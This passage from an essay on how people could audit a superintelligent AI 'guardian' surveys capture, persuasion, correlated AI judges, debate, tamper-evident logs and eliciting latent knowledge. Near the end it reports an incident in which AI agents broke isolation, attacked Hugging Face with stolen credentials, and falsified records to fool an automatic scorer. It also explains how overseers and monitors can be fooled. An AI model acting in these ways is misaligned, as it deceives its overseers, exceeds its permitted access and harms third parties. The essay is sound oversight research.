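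The guardian has more status than any banker. It is better than its auditors at nearly everything and may have saved their parents' lives. If it calls a rationing exercise a waste of time, an auditor who disagrees may feel foolish before finding any flaw in its reasoning.

The evidence for capture through shared outlook is weaker than for capture through money. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, concedes that he cannot easily prove it, because regulatory decisions have many causes at once and data on social ties are scarce. An auditor may also agree with the guardian because the guardian is right, which will be true more often than with a bank. Measures against shared outlook should therefore be modest enough that suspicion alone can justify them. Auditors could live and work among people who do not use the guardian much, and each team could include a member whose job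 is to argue for a failing grade. A team that spends its days disputing sound advice will work more slowly and make some bad arguments, and it may come to treat its official critic as a nuisance.

### Persuasion

The guardian could also talk an auditor out of a finding. AI systems are already more persuasive than expert humans in some settings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

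The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did, and 8.2 points more than randomly recruited members of the public did.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by 1.0 point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' own length and speed, with messages of about 50 words sent after about 90 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In a final experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers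 at raising donations to Save the Children.

Hackenburg and colleagues list the persuasion of human auditors among the dangers, but their experiments differ from an audit in two important ways. The participants were members of the public with no duty to check what they read, and the questions were about policy, which can't be settled by measurement. Auditors can measure some things directly, such as the number of bacteria in a sample. Knowledge of the issue also helped participants a little, as AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among those who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less. But the guardian would be far more capable than the systems in the study.

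The experiments give some support for restricting the guardian to short, slow messages, but this precaution would not make auditors safe. The AI with short messages still persuaded people about as well as coached debaters did, and a superintelligence might need fewer words. Limiting what the guardian's arguments can change would help more. Auditors could write down their finding before they hear from the guardian, and allow its explanation to trigger a new test but not to change the result. If the guardian says that a bad batch of chemicals spoiled the water tests, the auditors can repeat the tests with a fresh batch.

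Some explanations cannot be tested this way. The guardian might say it dropped a course on pathogens because the course would have helped terrorists. Auditors may condemn a sensible decision if they refuse to hear such explanations, but hearing them leaves the auditors open to persuasion again. A separate panel could hear the explanations and recommend leniency, with no power to change the published score.

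### Auditors whom the guardian taught

Unlike the plants in Gujarat, which had not taught chemistry to the people who measured their smoke, a guardian that taught its own auditors could mislead them without saying anything false. If it never taught them that one flood can disable both a main pump and its backup, they would not think to test for it.

The remedy is to school some auditors apart from the guardian, with human teachers, printed books and their own laboratories. A body of 300 auditors with 30-year careers needs only ten recruits a year, far too few to support schools of engineering, agriculture and medicine. The auditors would therefore have to belong to a larger community, perhaps several thousand people who run their own waterworks and hospital, because engineers who never operate a pump soon forget how. Members would have to accept worse medicine and teaching than their neighbours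 get. Adults can consent to this, but the guardian will already have educated them, and children young enough to avoid its teaching are too young to consent.

Under an outcome standard, such auditors would need only enough competence to tell whether somebody can do a job that humans used to do without the guardian. Gujarat's engineering colleges measured carefully and had no stake in the answer, and an isolated school could probably do the same for ordinary water and power systems. It would struggle with equipment that the guardian has redesigned. Because of its isolation, nobody outside would correct its mistakes.

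People can measure auditors' competence by planting faults, such as contaminated water samples, miswired model substations and volunteers who have agreed to fail, and counting how many the auditors miss. Suppose guardian-taught auditors miss 10 per cent of the faults and separately schooled auditors miss 30 per cent. The separately schooled group may still be the better choice to check a guardian-taught team's work. If the two groups miss faults independently, they will both miss only 0.30 × 0.10 = 3 per cent, whereas two guardian-taught teams with identical blind spots would both miss 10 per cent. People can check for independence by counting how often both groups miss the same planted fault. But they can only plant faults they know about, so the check might not cover faults that the guardian left out of everyone's education.

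### When a failing grade costs too much

Even independent and competent auditors may withhold a finding. Techdirt's *How The Federal Reserve's Own Culture Lets Wall Street Get Away With* (2014) gives a second-hand account of recordings in which US Federal Reserve employees discussed almost apologising to Goldman Sachs for their questions. They feared that the bank would stop giving them legally required information about its deals. Regulators cannot avoid some dependence on the firms they oversee. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a study of financial regulation, attributes this to firms knowing more than their regulators.

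People depend on the guardian for much more than information. Suppose auditors find that residents of the region can do 30 of the 100 critical tasks, half the threshold of 60. The heaviest penalty would be to switch the guardian off, but this would kill more residents the worse their training had been. Auditors who foresee this may look for reasons to raise the count to 60. They may honestly believe that a failing grade would only cause panic.

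One remedy is to have auditors publish the number on a fixed date, whatever it is, and have somebody else choose the response. Auditors could then no longer choose to stay silent, even when silence would be wise because a published list of missing skills would also inform anyone who wants to attack the region.

The region also needs penalties that it can survive imposing on the guardian. It could transfer teaching hours to human teachers, reserve more computers for training, or refuse to hand any further services to the guardian until residents pass. These penalties are mild, and the experience in Gujarat suggests that may not be enough. Alongside the audit reform, Duflo and colleagues raised the number of government inspections at some plants from about 1.4 a year to 3.1. The plants received more citations and closure warnings but no significant increase in costly penalties, and their pollution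 did not fall significantly. Refusing to hand over further services would at least stop the penalty from getting harder to use.

### Whether separate checks fail together

A region could appoint several auditors in the hope that one will succeed where another fails. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that this becomes less likely as the authority grows much more capable than the people overseeing it. He considers a superintelligence with a limited role in government and assumes it is at least trying to do its job.

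In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may explain its reasoning poorly, yet legislators can still question its officials, see whether inflation is on target and replace its leaders. Rost thinks such checks depend on a rough similarity in mental ability between those who govern and those they govern, which nobody has had to state. Legitimacy requires that people can follow the reasons for a decision, and accountability requires that they can evaluate performance. Non-domination, meaning that nobody holds uncontrolled power over them, requires that they can effectively contest decisions. All three depend on people's capacity to judge the authority independently, so when people lose that capacity, the checks weaken together.

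Rost allows for other causes of failure. A superintelligence might resist correction because it can. Legislatures might keep giving it more work because it does the work better. A single system is also a single point of failure, however well people understand it.

Simple arithmetic shows why a common cause matters. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20 per cent chance of missing a hollow programme. If they fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent. Now add a 10 per cent chance that the guardian is beyond the understanding of all three, in which case they all miss it. The probability becomes

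0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008 = 0.107,

or about 11 per cent. A hundred more auditors of the same kind could not bring it below 10.

The argument has a weakness in its definitions. Rost calls the gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer judge the authority well enough to keep the usual checks working, so it is almost true by definition that a radical gap weakens the checks. Whether the gap between people and the guardian is radical for a particular check remains open. Rost addresses the related objection that standards taken from democratic theory were bound to condemn an authority defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards produce varied results when applied to courts, central banks and other existing bodies. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever have met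 them.

The gap matters less for an outcome test, because auditors can count the bacteria in a bucket of water without understanding the guardian. Rost leaves room for such tests by suggesting that a superintelligence be limited to areas where people can assess outcomes. He also allows that his conclusions might change if several AI systems checked one another. But he warns that a superintelligence could foresee and shape the measures people use to judge it. If the guardian picks which residents fill the buckets, even an accurate count is useless for judging its training.

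His argument therefore applies most strongly to auditors who review the guardian's plans, question it about its reasons or certify its effort, because they all need to follow its thinking. It applies much less to auditors who measure what residents can do, though they can still fail together for more ordinary reasons, such as buying their instruments from the same factory. A region that can afford three auditors would do better with a team of separately trained engineers, a panel that picks names by rolling dice and a laboratory in another country than with three committees that read the guardian's explanations.

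## Using AI systems to check a stronger one

Separately trained engineers and a citizens' panel can test residents, but they only have time to cover a tiny part of what the guardian teaches. A random sample of lessons would be enough to find a fault that occurs in one lesson in a hundred, but only if auditors can recognise it. They might not if, for example, the fault is in a procedure for equipment that the guardian has redesigned. Auditors would also miss a fault spread over fifty lessons that each look sound.

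AI systems could read all the lessons and explain the equipment. The auditors might use a copy of the guardian, a weaker AI they have reason to trust, an AI that other people built separately, or two strong AIs that debate each other before a human judge.

### Copies and outsiders

A copy of the guardian would understand the lessons as well as the guardian does. It would catch occasional slips, such as a wrong voltage in one lesson, because two copies don't always make the same random mistakes. But if training left the guardian with a mistaken idea of how people learn, the copy has the same idea. If the guardian's goal is to keep people dependent, the copy probably shares that goal and could approve a poor course without the two communicating.

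An AI from another developer is more likely to notice such faults, but it would be hard to build one free of the guardian's influence, because the guardian may have written most of the textbooks and web pages a new AI would learn from. An AI trained only on older material would avoid that influence but know nothing about the redesigned grid. And an AI strong enough to follow everything the guardian does would be a second superintelligence that people have to trust.

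How much another checker adds depends on how often its errors coincide with those of the checkers already at work. Suppose *n* checkers each miss faults at the same rate. Record a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, let *v* be the variance of one checker's record, and let *r* be the correlation between any two. The variance of the total number of misses is *nv* + *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*, because each checker contributes *v* and each ordered pair contributes *rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average, *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. For *m* checkers with unrelated errors, the variance of the average is *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

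*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0, ten checkers are worth ten opinions, and with *r* = 1 they are worth one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine AI judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

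9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 opinions.

Since *m* cannot exceed 1/*r*, even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best single member 71.8 per cent. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

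Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so part of this shared error may arise because AI systems read them differently from people. But Kohli also found about two effective votes when the judges chose the better of two answers, a task on which the panel was far more accurate.

*SynthAVE* (2026) studied 21 configurations of AI judges that checked product data for online shops. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, adding a second judge from the same family gives the equivalent of 1.31 independent opinions, and adding one from a different family gives 1.49. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. A second judge from a different family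 is therefore a better choice than one from the same family, but with present AI systems the advantage is modest.

### Grading an AI auditor's independence

An auditor can also be independent in one respect and dependent in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components it shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

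| What must be independent | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The guardian or its operators review their own work | An outside body appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable rights of access |
| Components | The auditor runs on the same model, tools and computers as the guardian | The two share no component that learned from data, and the auditor has its own route to the data |
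| Evidence | The guardian's own account | Records that even the guardian's provider could not have fabricated unnoticed |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. For example, an auditor gets a 0 overall if a foreign government appoints it (3) but it runs a copy of the guardian (0) on the guardian's own account of its lessons (0). Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest grade because a system seeking an undeserved pass needs to defeat only one of the three protections. If a developer will not disclose where an AI auditor came from, the auditor's components can score at most 1.

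Using the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade discards information. In the scheme's numerical model, audits with an overall grade of 1 catch anywhere from none to 51.6 per cent of the faults they are least suited to catching, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors to publish all three grades. The model's detection rates are calculated from assumptions, not measured. For example, an internal team that uses an AI from the audited system's own family catches 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure assumes that 90 per cent of the AI's misses have a cause it shares with the audited system, and that the team reports 60 per cent of what the AI finds. Other plausible assumptions give anything from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent.

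The model is more useful for showing how much depends on shared errors. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, both miss 1 per cent. With *r* at 0.44, which is what nine judges worth two votes implies, the probability that both miss is

0.10² + 0.44 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.05.

A second checker then halves the number of missed faults, when an independent one would have cut it by nine tenths.

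The correlation between pairs of checkers is not enough to work out how often a whole panel fails. With these figures, nine checkers might all miss the same 4.6 per cent of faults if a shared component causes them all to miss certain faults, but only 0.9 per cent if some faults are just harder to find than others. Planting faults can help to show which explanation is right, provided that at least three checkers look for them.

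Auditors can also use programs that people write by hand. A program that checks whether a switching sequence would overload a power line is not trained on data, so it cannot have picked up the guardian's misconceptions. But it detects only the errors its programmers thought of, and even separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs.

### How far a weaker AI can reach

People might trust a weaker AI because they built it before the guardian existed and have studied it for decades. But the guardian could fool it. Engels tried to measure this danger with games in which one AI, the overseer, tries to stop or expose another.

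The measurements use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the opponent is rated *d* points higher, the weaker player wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

so a gap of 400 points leaves it one chance in eleven. Engels took each model's general ability from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which chatbot's answers people prefer, and then worked out how general ability translates into skill at each game. A general gap of 400 points can therefore produce different odds from one game to the next.

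| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AIs is defending the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another AI has put into a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, as a third AI narrates events | 9.4% |

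Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, so Debate is less safe than it looks next to the other games.

The estimates already assume that people use the best possible chain of overseers, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In a game that is even between equals, an overseer succeeds 9 per cent of the time across a 400-point gap, while two steps of 200 points both succeed 6 per cent of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage at each step, the single step succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the two steps both succeed 58 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76). So a chain helps only where the overseer already has an advantage.

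These percentages come from fitted curves, and the strongest model in the study was only 274 points above the weakest, so the figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolated. The models date from early 2025 or before and played roles the researchers gave them. The guardian would be much more than 400 points ahead of any AI that people understood well, and the odds are generally worse at larger gaps.

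The slopes of the curves may be more useful to auditors than the percentages. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, although mainly because stronger attackers more often produced a working program. Engels concludes that people should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability. Counting bacteria in disinfected water gives the overseer that starting advantage.

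A weaker AI could also reduce the work of human experts, up to a limit. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human-checked examples required by more than half. If auditors need experts to examine 1,000 of the guardian's lessons to estimate how many are sound, a weaker AI can bring that down to 500 at best. This limit applies to judging the guardian's work. Weaker AIs are more useful for marking residents' work, because an AI far weaker than the guardian may still know more than a resident about a topic such as how to isolate a damaged transformer.

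### A debate about one course

The judge of a debate does not have to be as clever as the debaters, because each debater looks for the other's mistakes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information, and one AI's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment.

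Suppose two AIs are debating whether a course teaches people to restart a power grid. The first, Alice, says it does, and the second, Bob, says it doesn't. Bob argues that the course never explains how the control room will reach distant substations when the telephones are dead. Alice replies that lesson 12 covers radios. Bob answers that those radios run for eight hours on a battery, that the restart in lesson 31 takes twenty hours, and that no lesson mentions charging them. If Alice has no reply, the judge can look up the two figures, search the course for chargers and award the debate to Bob. The judge doesn't have to read 600 hours of lessons or understand the rest of the restart.

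The debate is short because it follows only one line of argument. Bob may have had ten other complaints, but he picks the one he expects to hold up, and Alice loses if she cannot answer it. The exact wording of the claim is therefore important. For example, a course that omits battery chargers may still teach people to restart a grid that has plenty of spare batteries.

Irving and colleagues tested debate between AI systems on a very simple task. Two programs could see a whole image of a handwritten digit, but a third, the judge, could not. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not misreport. The judge identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 88.9 per cent from six pixels revealed in a debate. Its accuracy in debates fell to 74.4 per cent when the dishonest debater did not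 have to name its false digit in advance. Auditors could similarly require the guardian to state exactly what a course achieves before anyone challenges it.

### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program whose running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the question, such as its square or cube. Alone, this judge can answer questions in the class P. If one AI proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the pair can answer questions in NP, such as whether a large timetable can be arranged without clashes. With two perfect debaters making a polynomial number of statements, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long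 it takes.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. She then divides that half again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge can therefore check a count of nearly 80,000 primes by doing some addition and testing one number. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) strengthens the result by proving that the judge needs only about log *n* steps, up to a constant factor, for any problem that debate can decide, where *n* measures the size of the problem. Making the problem a thousand times larger would add only about ten steps, up to the same constant factor.

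The theorem assumes that the debaters really are opponents, that both play perfectly, and that the judge makes no error on the final step. Perfect play may require unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the comparison an analogy and do not expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They also warn that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he cannot refute.

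The easiest way to make the debaters equally capable is to have one AI play both sides, but this has the same problem as using copies. The rules let both sides give the same answer, so if Alice and Bob share a mistaken idea of how people learn, they may both approve the course, and the judge will hear no objection. They might also cooperate to deceive her. Engels mentions this danger, but the study's debates did not test it. An outside AI as strong as the guardian would be better in Bob's role, but people may not have one.

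The theory behind debate also assumes that AIs learn honesty over many debates in which lying loses. Auditors therefore can't expect it to apply if they just tell an already trained guardian to debate. People would have to train the debaters themselves, or at least control what rewards them.

The human judge is another weak point. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is familiar. A judge the guardian taught may find Alice's opening statement obvious and Bob's reply absurd. The guardian could also talk the judge into a false belief, as it could any auditor. In a debate, though, she at least hears a persuasive speaker on each side, and Bob can win by pointing out a trick. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, giving more weight to the reliable ones, and finding out which kinds of questions people judge badly.

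### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it is prime, splits the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one does, but he has to choose which range to challenge and will almost certainly choose wrongly, so Alice wins with a false claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and report that it arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

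Alice could defend a bad course in the same way. She could split it into 1,000 modules and argue that each one is sound and that together they are enough. Bob might suspect from experience with similar courses that trainees will fail, but be unable to find the faulty module. Auditors don't need him to find it if they can test trainees on restarting a real grid, because the test will show the failure. They need him most for courses on emergencies that nobody can safely stage.

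Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that Bob no longer has to locate the flaw. Alice, now called the prover, divides her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice must pick a part whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She then divides that part into smaller ones, and this continues until a human can judge what remains. Alice is rewarded for correctly identifying Bob's errors.

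If Alice divides the 1,000 modules into ten groups, Bob can say that exactly one group contains a fault and that each is equally likely to contain it, which is enough to reject the course. Alice does not know where the fault is either, so she will probably pick a sound group. Bob gave that group a 90 per cent chance of being sound, so his estimate is off by a tenth. In the next round, with ten smaller groups, he is off by about a hundredth, so Alice earns very little. If the course had been sound, she could have shown that Bob's doubts were baseless.

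Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can counter a dishonest prover using about as much computation as the prover, as long as each claim has only a few parts. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the verdict on any particular course could still be wrong. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the team traced to their definition of stability and corrected.

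Whether honest provers can win also depends on stability. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of up to ε in each part overturns the conclusion with a probability of at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. A grid restart in which all 40 steps must work is far less stable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing and no two fail together, the restart fails 40 per cent of the time, so ρ is 40. The number of debates needed for useful training grows roughly as ρ^*d*, where *d* is the number of layers into which Alice divides her claim. With two layers, the drug claim needs 16 debates and the restart claim needs 1,600, up to a constant factor.

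Bob can therefore defeat a good course by expressing a little doubt about every step. This is the safer kind of mistake, because auditors reject sound training rather than approve bad training, but it could make the method useless for long procedures. Alice would do better to argue from many separate results. If 20 out of 30 towns restarted their local grids in drills, a quarter of those successes would have to be false before the majority disappeared. So debate works best on the kind of evidence that an outcome standard already requires.

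### What AI help can judge in a curriculum

AI checkers work well for questions that the text of a course can answer. They can compare the lessons with the region's list of 25 power tasks, find instructions that contradict the equipment manual, and notice when two lessons assume different battery lives. They can also raise dangers that the guardian left out of the auditors' own schooling. For example, a critic could point out that a flood can disable a main pump and its backup together, and an auditor could then check the height of both pumps on a map. The critic must know about the danger and have a reason to mention it, so a copy of the guardian is the wrong choice.

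Debate might help with the effort standard. Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. If Alice recommends Alaska, Bob wins by naming somewhere better, so Alice should start with the best place she knows. Similarly, Alice could present the guardian's course as the best available, and Bob could win by producing a better one. The judge would only have to compare two courses, without knowing the ideal one. But people often misjudge how much they will learn from a lesson, so the judge might have to teach the courses to comparable groups and test what each group learned. If Bob cannot design a better course, or would prefer not to, the judge learns nothing from the debate about what the guardian held back.

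Claims about chance are harder to check. If Alice describes a simulated blackout in which trainees succeed, each event may be plausible even though the whole sequence would require extreme luck. Irving and colleagues know of no natural debate procedure that deals with this problem.

Reading the lessons also cannot show what trainees learned. A course can cover every task and survive every criticism but still leave trainees unable to do the work, because they were bored or because their tutors did the hard parts for them. Debaters can argue about whether this happened, but the judge can settle it only with facts it can trust. Irving and colleagues compare such a dispute to debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody reveals the coin. If one debater says that tutors gave trainees the answers and the other denies it, the judge needs a recording that the guardian could not have altered.

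## Obtaining evidence the AI did not produce

A recording of a lesson can show whether the tutor gave away the answers, but only if the guardian could not have edited it. Auditors can rank evidence by who could have altered it before they saw it. For example, if the guardian announces that the residents of one town restarted their local grid without help, auditors can ask who could have altered the evidence for that claim.

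| Evidence | Who could have altered it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The guardian's report that the drill succeeded | The guardian, at any time | Anything |
| Logs of the drill on the guardian's computers | The guardian, at any time | It may have edited or deleted entries |
| The same logs, with a fingerprint of them lodged with an outside witness | The guardian, until it lodged the fingerprint | The entries may have been false or incomplete from the start |
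| Readings that auditors took with their own meters | The auditors, and whoever made or handled the meters | Somebody may have rigged the meters or secretly helped the residents |

The ranking measures how much opportunity the AI has to cheat, so a report in the first row may still be true. Better evidence also takes longer to collect. Auditors can read a thousand reports in the time it takes to run one drill, so they would use their own readings to check a sample of the logs and rely on the logs for the rest. If a conclusion needs several pieces of evidence, it is only as reliable as the weakest of them.

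### How a tamper-evident log works

A tamper-evident log lets others detect that someone has changed a record, though it does not prevent the change. It uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called its fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function, nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same fingerprint as the first.

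The guardian's computer takes the fingerprint of the first lesson record, adds it to the second record, and takes the fingerprint of the two together. It adds that to the third record, and so on. If the guardian later changes record 400, the fingerprint at that point and every later one will change.

This is no protection if the guardian keeps the whole log, because it can change record 400 and recalculate the fingerprints from there on. The guardian therefore has to give the latest fingerprint every evening to an outside witness, such as a foreign laboratory that prints it in a newspaper. Auditors can later recalculate the chain on their own computer and compare the result with the printed fingerprint. The witness never sees the lessons, so residents keep their privacy. Publication also prevents the guardian from showing different logs to different auditors.

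Auditors can check a single record without the entire log. If the computer combines the records' fingerprints in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until only one is left, auditors need about 20 fingerprints to check any one of a million records.

The log has three weaknesses. First, the guardian can alter any record made since the last fingerprint, and it could invent a whole day of lessons in a fraction of a second. Second, it might discover a flaw in the hash function that no human knows about, so auditors should keep complete copies of some records on paper or film. Third, and more fundamentally, an intact log can still be false or incomplete, because a tutor could whisper the answer and then log an unaided success, or give half its lessons in a room without a recorder.

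Auditors can reduce the third weakness by installing their own recorders that send fingerprints directly to the witness. But somebody has to make and guard those recorders, and a microphone cannot pick up a hint that a tutor sends to a trainee's glasses.

### Why auditors cannot simply ask

The guardian presumably knows whether its tutors gave away answers. If people could train it to tell them what it knows, they would hardly need logs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why ordinary training might not achieve this.

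"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of cameras and traps. The AI predicts what the cameras would show after each possible course of action, and people choose the one whose predicted video looks best. Suppose one course of action lets a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks fine. But to predict it correctly, the AI probably had to work out that the diamond would be gone, so that knowledge is probably somewhere in its internal calculations.

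People could train a second program, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where they already know the answer. A reporter that translates what the AI has worked out into plain language would do as well in this training as one that says what a person watching the video would believe. The two give different answers only when the video deceives people, and in those cases people do not know which answer to reward. If people mistakenly label a few faked videos "the diamond is there", training will favour the reporter that imitates human judgement.

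Christiano and colleagues considered many remedies, and rejected each one if they could describe a plausible situation in which it fails:

- AI assistants could help people label harder cases correctly. This fails if the main AI has learned ways of predicting the world that no assistant can explain to people.
- Training could favour the simpler reporter. But if the AI's concepts are very unlike human ones, translating them may be more complicated than imitating a person.
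- Training could favour the faster reporter, but translation may also take more calculation than imitation.
- People could require the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. A person fooled by a good fake has consistent beliefs too, so the imitator would pass.

Judging proposals by an imagined worst case is demanding, and a proposal that fails this test might still work on a real system. But a superintelligence would be closer to the worst case than any system people have studied. If auditors ask the guardian whether residents can restart the grid, it may answer with what a careful auditor would conclude from the logs.

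Auditors can still be misled when they take their own measurements. If the guardian adds disinfectant to a bucket after a resident treats the water, the laboratory's bacteria count will be as misleading as the photograph of the diamond. Auditors therefore have to protect the water from tampering as well as control the equipment that tests it.

### Six days at OpenAI

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 left investigators with records that the AI agents under investigation had partly falsified. The agents were supposed to work in isolation on a test of hacking skill, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced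 AI, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's computers themselves. They also could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

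OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. During the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back for a third visit and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which the team already had. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the team learned of the falsified records only on this last visit. If OpenAI had kept to two days, the public report would probably have left out the falsified records.

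To test how complete their evidence was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, though sampling error could put that figure out by about six percentage points. The test could not detect messages that agents had sent by other routes, but separate searches suggested these were a small minority.

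About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The false entries METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot. The agents apparently wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. METR could not rule out subtler falsification that left no trace. A tamper-evident log would not have exposed these entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

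By 19 July, agents had gained administrator powers over computers that ran the message board, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had edited or deleted messages in a way that mattered, but could not rule it out. Fingerprints of the messages, given to a witness every evening, would have shown whether anybody had changed the earlier ones.

### When the analyst is one of the suspects

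Many transcripts were several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the three researchers could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked the most important claims by hand, but METR admits that they still had to defer substantially to the AI.

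Some of the errors were simple, such as when one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Bias was harder to correct. An agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI that summarised this episode did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The researchers had a second AI review the episode, and it suggested that the first AI might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly on the grounds that other agents had approved it.

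GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR states that its methods were not robust to deception by the analysis agents. The researchers did not notice any lies, but they were not confident that they would have caught them. They note that reading the transcripts might even have encouraged the model to collude with the agents it was investigating.

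METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered the material in the time available. Greenblatt lists several circumstances that made this investigation easier than future ones may be. The agents reasoned in ordinary language, they were not generally much more capable than people, and the team had no strong reason to expect the analysis agents to sabotage its work. Auditors of the guardian could not count on any of these circumstances.

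### Critics and the authors' defence

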